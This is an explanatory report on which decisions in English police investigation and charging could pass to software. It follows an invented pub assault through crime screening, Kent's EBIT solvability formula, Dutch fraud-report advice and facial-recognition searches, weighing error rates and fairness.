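# Human and machine decisions in police investigation and charging: which should stay with people

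## What is decided between a crime report and a charge, and by whom?

A criminal prosecution starts with a charge, the formal accusation that brings a suspect before a court. By then, police officers and prosecutors have decided whether to treat a report as a crime, whether to investigate it, whom to suspect and what evidence to pass on. In England and Wales, most cases of recorded crime end at one of these stages without a charge. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to do parts of this work, such as searching through evidence, advising on which cases to pursue and writing documents that prosecutors rely on. Whether they could properly do more depends a good deal on what each decision involves and what harm it can do.

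Take an ordinary case in an English town. At closing time a man called Owen rings the police from outside a pub. A stranger has punched him in the face, his lip is split and a tooth feels wrong. A barmaid saw some of it, and a camera on the shop opposite covers the pavement. (Owen is invented, as is everyone else in the case. The rules are real.)

### From the phone call to the case file

The police first decide whether Owen has described a crime. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of the software used across British criminal justice, lists the national standards that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sets for this decision. The main one, the National Crime Recording Standard, has a low bar. A call handler or officer records a crime if, on the balance of probabilities, the reported events amount to one in law and no credible evidence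 points the other way. They don't need a suspect to do so. If the police log the call as a late-night disturbance instead, they won't investigate the assault Owen reported or count it in the crime figures.

The next step is screening, in which the police decide, after the first enquiries, whether to investigate a recorded crime further or close it. A supervisor or a dedicated desk usually makes this decision, and no statute sets a test for it. The main public prosecutor in England and Wales is the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). Its published rulebook, the *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, leaves the police to decide how to use their resources, including whether to start or continue an investigation. The decision depends largely on solvability, which is how likely the case is to end in a charge, caution or similar outcome if the police investigate further. They also consider harm and the victim's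 vulnerability. Owen could lose the chance of a detection, the police term for a case that ends with an identified offender and a formal outcome. This can happen quickly, since shop cameras tend to record over old footage.

If the case stays open, an investigating officer chooses the lines of enquiry. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the officer has a legal duty to pursue all reasonable lines, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. Prosecutors can advise on this but, under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, cannot direct the police, though they may later count ignored advice against the case. They would seldom hear of a pub punch this early, because the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) reserves early advice mainly for serious, sensitive or complex cases. So one officer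 decides whether to fetch the footage from the shop, which may show either a stranger or Owen throwing the first punch. If the officer never collects it, one of the two men loses evidence that would have helped him, and neither will know which of them it was.

The barmaid thinks the other man is called Ryan and drinks there on Fridays. To arrest him without a warrant under section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a constable needs reasonable grounds for suspecting that he committed the offence and for believing that an arrest is necessary, for instance to allow a prompt and effective investigation. If an arrest isn't necessary, the police can invite him to a voluntary interview. Reasonable suspicion falls a long way short of proof, so a constable could arrest Ryan even if the barmaid has the wrong man. The police can ordinarily hold him for up to 24 hours before they must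 charge or release him, and they can take his fingerprints and DNA.

Next the officer builds the case file, which contains the statements, summaries and evidence lists that police send to the person who decides on a charge. The charging guidance sets a National File Standard for the file's contents. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, sixth edition* (2020), which applied until November 2026, the police had to include in a request for a charging decision a factual summary, the suspect's explanation, an analysis of the case's strengths and weaknesses, and the enquiries they had chosen not to make. If they could not supply video in time, an officer who had watched it had to describe it in a statement, including anything that helped the defence. Ryan or his solicitor may send in material of their own, but the prosecutor learns about the case mostly from the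 officer's account. If that account omits the barmaid's remark that Owen had been shoving people all evening, Ryan may face a charge that a fuller file would have prevented.

### Charge, caution or no further action

In an assault case, who makes the final decision can depend on an injury such as a damaged tooth, because the injury largely determines the offence. In *The law in action* (Hill, 2023), a speech he gave as Director of Public Prosecutions (the head of the CPS), Max Hill used an assault to explain how prosecutors choose between battery and assault causing actual bodily harm. Battery means applying unlawful force to someone, intentionally or recklessly, and carries at most six months in prison. Assault causing actual bodily harm carries up to five years. CPS guidance separates them largely by injury. Superficial cuts, swelling and minor bruising point to battery, while damaged teeth,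 broken bones or cuts that need stitches point to actual bodily harm.

Under the sixth edition, the police could charge an ordinary battery themselves but had to refer actual bodily harm to a prosecutor. The seventh edition replaced it on 17 November 2026. The next day, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) announced that the new edition extends police charging powers, with shoplifting as the main example. The broad division is still the one that *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes, in which the police charge less serious offences and the CPS decides the rest.

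Whoever decides must apply the same charging test, officially the Full Code Test, which consists of two questions taken in order.

1. *Is there a realistic prospect of conviction?* Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors this means that an objective, impartial and reasonable court, properly directed on the law, is more likely than not to convict. The prosecutor considers whether the court could admit the evidence, whether it is reliable and credible, and whether any other material might alter the picture. The likely defence counts too, so if Ryan claims that he hit Owen to protect himself, the prosecutor has to judge how a court would receive that. A case that fails here must stop, however serious it is.
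2. *Is prosecution in the public interest?* The prosecutor considers the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and whether sources of information need protection. These questions carry no fixed weights, and a single factor can outweigh several others.

The first question sets a much lower standard than the one in court, where magistrates or a jury may convict only if they are sure. A prosecutor can therefore charge Ryan without deciding that he is guilty. A narrow exception, the Threshold Test, covers serious cases in which the evidence is still incomplete and there are substantial grounds to oppose bail. A case involving a single punch would rarely meet its five conditions.

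Suppose Ryan is 19, has no record and admits the punch. The decision-maker may prefer a caution, a formal warning that spares him a trial but goes on his police record. If there isn't enough evidence, the decision-maker takes no further action, and Ryan gets written notice with a warning that the case can reopen if new evidence appears. Owen gets no trial and may feel that nobody believed him, although the Code for Crown Prosecutors states that a decision not to charge doesn't mean that no crime took place.

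### The same punch in Ohio and Utrecht

In the United States, both arrest and charge require probable cause, a reasonable factual basis for believing that the person committed a crime. This is a lower standard than a realistic prospect of conviction, though many prosecutors' offices, including federal ones, require more than probable cause as a matter of policy. The Supreme Court held in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) that, when there is probable cause, the decision whether to prosecute and on what charge generally belongs to the prosecutor alone. Someone in Owen's position in the United States would have almost no means of forcing a charge.

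Dutch prosecutors take control much earlier than English ones. A Dutch public prosecutor leads the criminal investigation and can give the police orders, which an English prosecutor cannot do. In a routine assault case, though, the police still do most of the work under general instructions. Dutch prosecutors may drop a provable case on public-interest grounds, but a victim who objects can complain to a court of appeal under Article 12 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the court can order a prosecution.

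### Discretion, and the case nobody reopens

Discretion is the authority to choose between several lawful courses of action. Every step in Owen's case involves some, but the amount varies. Hill called the public-interest question a reasoned assessment built on defined questions, not an open-ended exercise of discretion. His own figures show how much room for judgment those questions leave. Of 25 cases of suspected assisted suicide that he had decided as Director, 23 ended without a prosecution, 12 of them on public-interest grounds. Hill's point has some force at the charging stage, where the criteria are public and prosecutors record their reasons. It has much less at screening, where a supervisor with forty new crimes and six detectives is mainly deciding how to use people's time.

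Other people soon review a decision to act. If the police charge Ryan, a prosecutor reviews the file before the first hearing, a defence lawyer challenges it, and a court rules on it. If a supervisor closes the case on the second morning, Owen may get a message, but nobody does the further investigation that would have shown whether closing it was a mistake. The police records then don't distinguish a case that could have been solved from one that couldn't.

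The new charging guidance lets the police close more cases without a prosecutor seeing them. Under the sixth edition, the police had to refer a case within the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) remit once the evidence was strong enough, even if they thought prosecution would not serve the public interest. Under the seventh, an investigator may close such a case on public-interest grounds without referring it. In October 2026, the CPS promised in *Victims to receive clearer communication on charging decisions* to tell victims across England and Wales directly whether it has charged and why, after pilots that reached about 34,000 people. That will help people whose cases reach a prosecutor, but not someone like Owen, whose case the police closed on their own.

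### Four roles for a machine

A machine can enter this chain in four roles.

*Sorting* means filtering or ranking material, as evidence-search software does, so that a person knows where to look. *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a Home Office release of July 2026, estimates that an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. Ministers plan legislation to let officers use AI to identify and sort such files. In the pub case, sorting would mean searching the evening's footage for a man in a red jacket.

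*Recommending* means proposing what the decision should be. For example, Kent Police built a tool to screen minor assaults and public order offences. An officer answers eight questions, and the software recommends further investigation, closure or a supervisor's review.

*Drafting* means producing text that people treat as part of the case. Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried using a language model (an AI system that produces text from a prompt) to generate police witness statements.

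*Deciding* means that a machine's output takes effect without a person weighing the case. The nearest everyday example, from outside criminal charging, is the Dutch speed camera system, where the process from number plate to posted fine is largely automatic. The facts are only a speed and a plate, and the rule leaves almost nothing to judge. Criminal charging is far less automated. In 2022 the CPS used no algorithm in its charging decisions, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*. In the United States, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, advise that algorithms alone should never determine a charge.

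Sorting, recommending and drafting are forms of decision support, in which a system informs or recommends and a person formally decides. The law in Britain and the European Union restricts solely automated decisions, which are those with no meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. A sergeant who approves two hundred recommended closures in a morning has formally decided each of them, but it is hard to call that involvement meaningful.

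Even a conscientious sergeant can be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A tool can also sway a decision without recommending anything. Calder and colleagues expect police to use language models directly in community policing, intelligence and investigation, with indirect effects on charging and trial, because the prosecutor reads material from those earlier stages. If a video search misses the thirty seconds in which Owen swings first, no later reader will think to ask for them.

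### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no", but the question changes from step to step. At screening, the question is whether further investigation would solve the case. After a false positive, a detective spends some hours pursuing footage that turns out to be useless. A false negative, or missed case, closes Owen's case even though the footage would have identified his attacker. When police name a suspect, the false positive is the serious error, because it puts an innocent man in a cell.

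How accurate a screening tool seems depends on which errors people count. Suppose the police would solve 20 of 100 assaults like Owen's if they investigated them all. A tool marks 30 for investigation, including 16 of the solvable ones, and 70 for closure, including the other 4. It has produced 14 false positives and 4 missed cases. The force could truthfully report that only about 6 per cent of its closures were wrong, while Owen's lawyer could truthfully reply that the tool missed one in five solvable assaults. Marking more cases for investigation would catch some of those four, but detectives would also spend more time on cases they could not solve.

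Errors are harder even to define at the charging stage. Since the test is whether conviction is more likely than not, a prosecutor who applies it perfectly will still lose some trials, so an acquittal doesn't prove that the charge was wrong. Calder and colleagues describe an error more practically, as a case going forward when it should not or stopping when it should have gone forward. They also point out that the same defect can cause either. Suppose a drafting tool adds to Owen's statement a claim he never made, that he got a clear look at his attacker's face. If the other evidence is weak, that sentence may be enough to get Ryan charged. If the other evidence is strong, the defence may find the addition by checking the statement against the interview recording and use it to discredit Owen, and a sound case can collapse.

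## Can an algorithm decide which crimes are worth investigating?

The morning after the punch, someone in the police force has to decide whether to give Owen's case to an investigator or close it. Researchers have known for almost sixty years that the most important fact at this point is whether the victim can name a suspect. *Solving burglary offences* (Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee, 2019) traces this research back to a 1967 American study of 1,905 crimes, in which police solved 86 per cent of cases where the victim named a suspect and 12 per cent of cases where nobody was named.

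A screening tool uses regularities like this to score each new case. Kent Police, a large county force in south-east England, developed the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) in 2017 and began using it across the county in January 2018. EBIT covers minor assaults and public order offences, and could have handled a report like Owen's.

### How Kent's tool handles a minor assault

*The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool and its first tests. Three of the four authors were Kent officers, including the chief constable, so this is the force's account of its own tool, but it includes enough figures for outsiders to check the conclusions. Kent wanted the tool because of the volume of cases. Recorded assaults and public order offences in England and Wales had doubled in five years, mainly because the recording rules changed,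 while the number ending in a charge or caution had hardly risen or fallen. These cases also take a lot of work for their size, because victim and suspect have usually met face to face and the police often need an arrest and interviews to establish what happened.

The process has five steps.

1. *Exclusions.* The tool does not cover domestic abuse, hate crime or any assault serious enough to charge as more than common assault. HMICFRS's *Kent PEEL 2018*, a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, adds crimes involving vulnerable victims to the exclusions and notes that an officer always investigates them. If Owen's tooth is broken, his case bypasses the tool. Suppose a dentist finds it sound.
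2. *Eight questions.* After the preliminary investigation, someone in the control room reviews the report and answers eight yes-or-no questions. Does the victim support a prosecution? Is there a named suspect? A cooperative witness? CCTV evidence? Evidence from a police officer? Forensic evidence? Is the case connected to others? Did the report reach the police within 28 days?
3. *The score.* The software converts the answers into a score between 0 and 1, which it stores but does not display. At 0.5 or above, it recommends further investigation.
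4. *Public interest.* For a lower score, the user answers further questions, which experienced Kent officers wrote. They ask whether the victim has suffered other crimes in the past year or earlier ones by the same suspect, whether the victim qualifies for enhanced support, and whether there was a position of trust between the two. If there is a named suspect, they also ask about criminal history, bail and prison licence. Some questions trigger a review with a single yes, while others need two.
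5. *Review.* A supervisor then weighs the score together with these circumstances, and can order an investigation, refer the victim to another service or close the case. If nothing triggers a review, the software recommends closure pending further evidence.

A supervisor therefore sees a low-scoring case only if one of the public-interest questions flags it. Owen is a first-time victim of a stranger. If his score is low, a control-room worker can close his case on the software's recommendation without a supervisor seeing it.

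Kent also made a choice about fairness when it built the formula. In its data, police solved fewer cases when the victim had been drinking, and who reported the crime also made some difference. Both facts had some predictive value, but McFadzien and colleagues left them out because they thought treating drunk victims differently from sober ones would damage the tool's legitimacy. Owen benefits from this omission because he had been in a pub until closing time.

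### Working out a score

Kent derived the formula from 1,004 of its own cases from 2016, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best separate two outcomes, here solved and unsolved. The published version is:

z = −6.758 + 2.387 VS + 3.464 S + 1.606 D + 0.3799 W + 0.6758 C + 0.6293 MC + 1.413 PE + 1.904 FE

Each letter code equals 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. VS stands for the victim's support, S for a named suspect, D for a report within 28 days, W for a cooperative witness, C for CCTV, MC for multiple connected cases, PE for police evidence and FE for forensic evidence. The total, z, is the logarithm of the odds that the case belongs with the solved ones. A second step turns it into a score:

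score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Take a prompt report with a willing victim, a named suspect and nothing else. The total is −6.758 + 2.387 + 3.464 + 1.606 = 0.699, which gives a score of 0.67. The same arithmetic gives these results for other cases:

| Case (reported within 28 days unless stated) | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Willing victim, named suspect | 0.699 | 0.67 |
| Named suspect, but the victim does not support prosecution | −1.688 | 0.16 |
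| Willing victim, CCTV and a witness, no named suspect | −1.709 | 0.15 |
| Willing victim, CCTV, a witness and a named suspect | 1.755 | 0.85 |
| Willing victim, named suspect, reported after 28 days | −0.907 | 0.29 |
| Prompt report and nothing else | −5.152 | 0.01 |

Owen's case could fall in either the third row or the fourth, because the formula has no separate value for a suspect identified by only a first name. If the person entering the case counts the barmaid's "Ryan" as a named suspect, it scores 0.85 and gets an investigator. If not, it scores 0.15 and probably doesn't get one.

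The weights also rule out whole groups of cases. A case with no named suspect scores only 0.25, even if a willing victim reports promptly and there is a witness, CCTV and connected cases. It needs police or forensic evidence to cross the threshold. A case with a named suspect, a witness, CCTV and connected cases but without the victim's support scores 0.499, just below the threshold.

After correction, a score of 0.67 means that the police have about a 28 per cent chance of solving the case, not 67 per cent. The correction is needed because Kent built the formula on a sample in which nearly half the cases were solved (482 solved, 522 unsolved). It chose that mix because solved cases are rare and a random sample would have contained too few to learn from. In the random sample that Kent later used for testing, police had solved 139 of 931 cases, about 15 per cent. The usual correction is to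 multiply the odds by the ratio between the real odds and the sample's odds, here (139/792) ÷ (482/522), or about 0.19. A score of 0.67 means odds of roughly 2 to 1, which the correction reduces to 0.38 to 1, or 28 per cent. The 0.5 threshold becomes about 16 per cent.

So the tool recommends investigating cases that are much more likely to fail than succeed, which is sensible if the aim is to miss few solvable ones. The correction reduces every case's odds by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and Kent can use the scores to rank cases. But a supervisor who read 0.67 as "probably solvable" would be badly misled.

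### From 931 old cases to 7,947 live ones

For the test sample, Kent already knew how each case had ended and compared that with what the tool would have recommended.

| | Police solved it | Police did not solve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked for investigation | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| Marked for closure | 26 | 616 | 642 |
| Total | 139 | 792 | 931 |

The tool would have closed 26 of the 139 cases that police did solve, or 19 per cent. McFadzien and colleagues stress that only 3 per cent of the results were false negatives, but they get that figure by dividing the 26 missed cases by all 931, most of which nobody was going to solve anyway.

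In return, the force would have investigated 289 cases instead of 931 and kept 113 of its 139 detections. It would have detected 39 per cent of the cases it investigated.

In the first six months of 2018, staff ran 7,947 live cases through the tool, and the force allocated 3,427 of them (43 per cent) for further investigation. Police solved 175 of those, or about one in twenty, whereas the test result had suggested they would solve one in every two or three.

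McFadzien and colleagues do not explain the drop, and their figures can't separate the possible causes. The cases may have changed. HMICFRS reported that Kent recorded 34.7 per cent more crime in the year to March 2018, partly because its recording had improved, and many of the extra reports may have been hard to prove. The people answering the questions had also changed. Experienced detectives had helped to code the old files, whereas control-room staff answered for live cases, and the tool let through a larger share of these. The 2016 sample may also have included assaults that officers had more or less solved at the scene, which would have made the tool look good without any further investigation.

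In live use, almost 1,200 cases scored 0.67, the score for a willing victim and a named suspect with no other evidence. Many of these were presumably one person's word against another's. They pass the threshold comfortably but contain little to persuade a prosecutor.

The ranking held up better than the detection rate did. Among the allocated cases, those in the highest-scoring quarter were 2.7 times as likely to end in a detection as those in the lowest. Half of the unsolved cases scored below 0.75, but only a quarter of the solved ones did. By raising its threshold to 0.75, Kent could have avoided about half of its fruitless investigations but would have lost a quarter of its detections, and no formula can settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

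### The mistakes that a closed case hides

Police who use such a tool quickly learn which of the investigations it recommended were fruitless, but not which of the cases it advised them to close could have been solved. Those cases stay unsolved in police records, as the tool predicted, so its wrong predictions look correct.

A few of the cases that Kent's tool had not allocated for investigation still ended in a detection. Most of these were reopened because new evidence came to light, often CCTV footage or a suspect's name, which an investigator would have looked for.

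The problem may go back further, to the cases Kent used to build the formula. A case from 2016 could be unsolved because nobody could have solved it or because nobody tried very hard. In 2018 HMICFRS found that Kent officers were very likely to close a case if the victim wasn't fully engaged, often without meaningful further investigation and sometimes without contacting the suspect. Over a quarter of all recorded crimes in the year to March 2018 ended with an identified suspect and a victim who didn't support action. The inspectorate told the force to pursue such cases more effectively. Yet the victim's support is the second most important factor in the formula, multiplying the odds of a case being solved by about eleven. Part of that weight is surely justified, since an assault is hard to prove without the victim's help, but the rest may reflect the police habit of closing cases when victims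 weren't fully engaged.

Retraining the tool on its own results would make this worse. If the police close nearly every stranger assault, the new data will show that these cases almost never end in a detection, and the new formula will score them even lower. The records are also unreliable. HMICFRS checked 72 Kent cases for *PEEL 2025–27* (2026) and found the correct outcome code on only 48. Some of the others still had enquiries outstanding, and in some the police had recorded the suspect as unknown after identifying one.

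Police can check whether the tool closes solvable cases by investigating a random selection of those it would close. *Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) describes a test in Kent, with funding from the force, that sent 788 randomly selected cases of minor, non-domestic violence for full investigation, whatever the tool recommended. The tool had marked 428 of them for closure and 360 for investigation. Police solved 3 of the 428 and 19 of the 360.

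The best evidence for the tool is that the police needed about 143 investigations for each detection among the cases marked for closure, compared with 19 among the rest. Because cases went forward at random, the result doesn't depend on a supervisor's hunch about which closures deserved a second look.

It is harder to accept McFadzien and Sherman's claim that the result was an improvement in accuracy over the original tests. The share of closures that were wrong fell from 4 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but the share of all cases that police solved also fell, from 15 per cent to under 3. When so few cases are solvable, a rule that closed every case would be right 97 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison is the share of solved cases that the tool would have closed, which was 3 out of 22, or 14 per cent, against 19 per cent in the original test. With only 22 solved cases, the true figure could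 plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 35 per cent, so the check can't show whether the tool had become better or worse at identifying solvable cases.

A force that wanted to keep checking the tool's accuracy would need a fairly large sample. Kent's tool left about 4,500 cases unallocated in its first half-year, so investigating a random one in twenty would mean about 225 extra investigations. If 0.7 per cent of the tool's closures were wrong, the force would expect one or two detections from the sample, and if 4 per cent were wrong, about nine. A sample of that size could reveal a serious decline in accuracy, but not a small one. The investigators should also not know which cases the tool had marked for closure, because they may put less effort into them.

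### Burglary in Norfolk

In 2018 Norfolk Police, in the east of England, tried a similar approach to burglary, which most victims take more seriously. According to the BBC's *Norfolk Police could use computer to decide burglary investigations*, the tool drew on data from thousands of burglaries and, after an officer had visited the scene, used 29 factors to advise whether the case was worth pursuing. Staff could override it. The Mail on Sunday reported that the force had "quietly closed" hundreds of burglary cases based on their prospects. A chief superintendent denied that officers would follow the advice blindly and said the force would evaluate the trial before deciding whether to keep using the tool, but no results appear to be public.

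Olphin and colleagues published a model that predicts how likely a burglary is to lead to a detection. They used 9,655 burglaries from one unnamed British police force, building the model on half of them and testing it on the other half. Information about a suspect, DNA, and a short gap between the last time the property was known to be safe and the discovery of the burglary all made a detection more likely. The absence of CCTV made it less likely. They left arrests out of the formula because police who have someone in custody must investigate anyway.

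Olphin and colleagues compared two possible cut-offs. The cautious one kept 93 per cent of the solvable burglaries and cut investigations by a third, or about 1,049 a year. The stricter one kept 87 per cent and cut investigations by about 1,321. The stricter cut-off would therefore spare the force another 272 investigations a year, but lose six more of every hundred solvable burglaries. They leave that choice to police leaders, and suggest that a force might set the cut-off differently for more harmful crimes.

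National policy has since moved away from closing burglary cases early. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, states in *Allocation for further investigation* (2023) that forces should assign every residential burglary, including attempts, for further investigation. A tool could still help decide which burglaries a detective visits first. But a force that used one to close home burglaries after the first visit would go against the guidance, however accurate the tool was.

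### Online fraud in the Netherlands

Dutch police use a tool that works even earlier, while a victim is still filling in the report. It deals with online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and sellers who take the money and send nothing, and advises people whether what happened to them looks like fraud. Bex (2023), in *The National Police Lab AI*, puts the volume at more than 40,000 reports a year. Bex directs the lab, a partnership between universities and the Dutch police, which helped develop the tool.

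He explains it with an invented report. A buyer sees a bicycle online, and the seller offers to post it, saying he lives far away. The buyer pays, receives nothing, and then learns from Facebook that the seller lives nearby. Text-analysis software extracts three facts from this account: the buyer paid, the bicycle didn't arrive, and the seller gave a false location. The tool then applies a set of rules with exceptions, based on Dutch criminal law and police policy, to determine whether the facts point to fraud. The account doesn't yet establish whether the buyer waited long enough or whether the delivery itself went wrong. The buyer gets a further question only if the answer could still change the conclusion. If the buyer has waited less than five days, the tool recommends against filing an official report for now and gives the reason.

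Kent's tool predicts whether the police will solve a case, whereas the Dutch one assesses whether the account describes a crime, which makes its advice easier to challenge. A buyer who reads "you did not wait five days" can check the date and correct it, but Owen could do little with a score of 0.15, even if he saw it.

The Dutch tool also leaves the choice with the victim. The *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, in the government's Algorithm Register, states that people can ignore the advice and that the police process every report they file. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that 72 per cent of people advised not to report did so anyway. The researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen then rewrote the advice to give a specific reason in each case, such as that the police list the shop as trustworthy. In an experiment, only 9.4 per cent of people given such a reason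 still chose to report. Bex's figures are less striking. In experiments with more than 1,700 participants, 40 to 60 per cent still reported without an explanation and 20 to 35 per cent did with one. Someone who has really lost several hundred euros may be harder to persuade than a participant in a study.

Good explanations spare the police needless reports when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, they make a real victim more likely to give up. That person never files a report, so the police have no closed case to reopen and nothing to sample, and the promise to process every report doesn't help. To find these mistakes, the police would have to contact a random selection of people who followed the advice, or check whether other buyers later reported the same seller.

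### Time saved, and whose cases close

Even without a tool, the police would not investigate everything. Dearden, in *Police failing to properly investigate quarter of thefts and assaults*, reported inspectors' findings that forces commonly screened out crimes they considered low risk as demand grew. A supervisor with too many cases will use some rule to close some of them, and Kent's rule is at least written down. Cases that produce the same eight answers get the same recommendation in Dover and in Maidstone. An outsider can work out how the formula treats a victim whose attacker is unidentified, but would need months of observation to learn how a supervisor does. None of this shows whether the formula chooses better than officers do.

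The time saved appears substantial. In the original test, Kent would have lost 26 detections to avoid 642 investigations, or about 25 investigations for each detection lost. The force argues that minor assaults account for very little of the total harm from crime and that officers could spend the time on serious violence. But McFadzien and colleagues count cases and don't measure how many hours detectives gained or how they used them. If the time went into paperwork, victims of minor assaults lost their chance of an investigation with little benefit to anyone.

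The most troubling objection is that people attacked by a stranger are more likely to lose that chance. A named suspect multiplies the odds by 32, and victims can usually supply a name only if they know their attacker. A newcomer to the town, or a man who sleeps in a doorway with no camera nearby, is as deserving as a victim whose neighbour hit him, but his case comes with less evidence. The public-interest questions help some of these people, mainly those who have been victims before, but they wouldn't help Owen.

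Defenders can reply that investigating a case with no prospect of being solved helps no one. Olphin and colleagues make this argument about vulnerable burglary victims, whose vulnerability was not significantly related to whether police solved the case. They suggest that police could offer these victims support and security advice instead of sending a detective to a burglary that nobody will solve. That seems right for a truly hopeless case, provided the victim receives the support.

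The difficulty is telling hopeless cases from neglected ones. Olphin and colleagues describe a theory from the 1980s that divides crimes into three groups: those solved with almost no effort, those that police can solve if they make an effort, and those that no reasonable effort will solve. Detectives make the most difference in the middle group. A solvability score predicts how likely a detection is, not how much an investigation would add. An assault seen by a police officer who knows the attacker scores very highly, though it may need only an hour's work. If the only lead is a stranger's face on a shop's camera, the case scores poorly, but showing the picture around the local pubs for two days might be the only way to solve it.

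In Kent's random check, police investigated 428 low-scoring cases and solved 3. So with the effort Kent normally gave to a minor assault, the middle group was small among the cases marked for closure. The check doesn't show what a more determined investigation would have found, but few forces could afford one for every minor assault.

Screening out cases can also damage public confidence, which detection figures don't measure. In a report on burglary, robbery and similar offences, HMICFRS (2022) found that screening could overlook the complexity and harm of these crimes. The chief inspector called the low charge rates unsustainable and warned that the public was likely to lose confidence in the police. Even when the statistics justify closing a case, the victim may decide not to report the next crime. If enough victims do this, the police lose reports that might have connected one attack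 to another.

Regular random checks would weaken some of these objections. They would measure the tool's errors and also give every closed case a small chance of a proper investigation, including the cases of people who would never think to ask for a review.

### Screening in 2026, and the arrival of language models

It is not clear whether Kent still uses EBIT. The chapter on investigations in the inspectorate's 2026 report doesn't mention it. According to the report, Kent told inspectors it had invested £1.9 million in artificial intelligence and considered tools such as Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, useful for operational and administrative work. The Dutch tool was still in use when its register entry last changed, in November 2025.

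Openly closing whole categories of crime has become harder to defend in England and Wales. Since 2023, national guidance has committed police to following every reasonable line of enquiry. In March 2025, the inspectorate HMICFRS published *An inspection into how effectively the police investigate crime*, which made 11 recommendations on handling common offences. Professional Security reported that some forces told inspectors they no longer screened out crimes such as low-value theft. The report also passed on the view that a lack of investigation amounted to screening out in practice, and police had no clear explanation of what "reasonable" meant.

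Human supervision of these closures is patchy. In the inspectorate's latest review of Kent, supervisors had overseen the closure effectively in 49 of 73 cases, and some said they had too many investigations to review them all on time. Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026) reports that by September 2026 inspectors had assessed 13 forces under their new regime and rated none of them good at investigating crime. Forces in that position have an obvious reason to want software that sorts cases.

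*Policing and Artificial Intelligence* (Muir and O'Connell, 2025) surveyed police technology chiefs in England and Wales. Only nine forces replied, but the AI uses they listed as current or under consideration included automated triage. The report also describes trials of software that sorts and directs messages and calls from the public. In the United States, AI already helps to triage non-emergency calls in some call centres. This sorting of calls and messages happens before anyone decides whether to investigate. There is no public evidence that a police force lets a language model choose which recorded crimes to pursue.

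A language model would remove one practical obstacle, the need to code officers' free-text notes by hand. Researchers had to do this in the study by Olphin and colleagues, where about half of the factors that helped to predict a burglary detection came from such notes. If an officer wrote that the burgled house had no CCTV but that a camera across the road had filmed the offenders, a keyword search for "no CCTV" would wrongly record that there was no footage. A language model would probably interpret the note correctly, and could also use a detail such as "Ryan, drinks here on Fridays", where Kent's form accepts only a yes or a no.

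But free text contains many details that Kent's eight questions leave out, including names, accents, neighbourhoods and whether the victim was drunk. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such details affect 11 language models. They wrote pairs of emergency calls that were identical except for one detail, such as a reference to Islamic dress or to a suspect being a Black man, and had the models rank each call's urgency. The detail hardly mattered when the facts made the urgency plain, but it shifted the rankings when the urgency was ambiguous, most of all for religious appearance and not always in the same direction.

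The test concerned how fast to send officers, so it doesn't show how a model would screen crimes for investigation. Still, a minor assault with a little evidence on each side is the sort of ambiguous case in which the bias appeared. Before using a model, a force could run the same test on its own old files, changing only the victim's name or the suspect's description and checking whether the recommendation changed.

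## When a machine names a suspect, what must a person establish before an arrest?

Suppose Owen's case stays open and an officer collects the footage from the shop opposite the pub. It shows a man in a red jacket throwing a punch, and for about a second he faces the camera. The barmaid knows him only as Ryan. The officer can send the clearest frame for a face search, which may produce a full name and address within minutes. The officer then has to decide how far to rely on that name.

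### From a photograph to a list of names

British police run these searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests on the system. The software finds the face in the submitted picture, known as the probe image, and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this with the stored templates, gives each pair a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring faces. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

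The score measures how similar two templates are. It is not the probability that they come from the same person, which also depends on whether the offender is in the database. In the tests, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where the database contained that person's photograph.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and 400 of the offenders have a photograph in the database. The software finds 396 of them and, on a generous assumption, always ranks them first. In the other 604 searches, everyone it lists is innocent. If it always returns the closest faces it has, the top candidate is the wrong person in 60 per cent of searches, even though the software missed only four of the offenders it could have found. If only 100 of the offenders were in the database, the top candidate would be wrong in 90 per cent.

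A bigger database is also more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the person being sought. Software that wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons would return about 19 false matches in a search of 19 million images.

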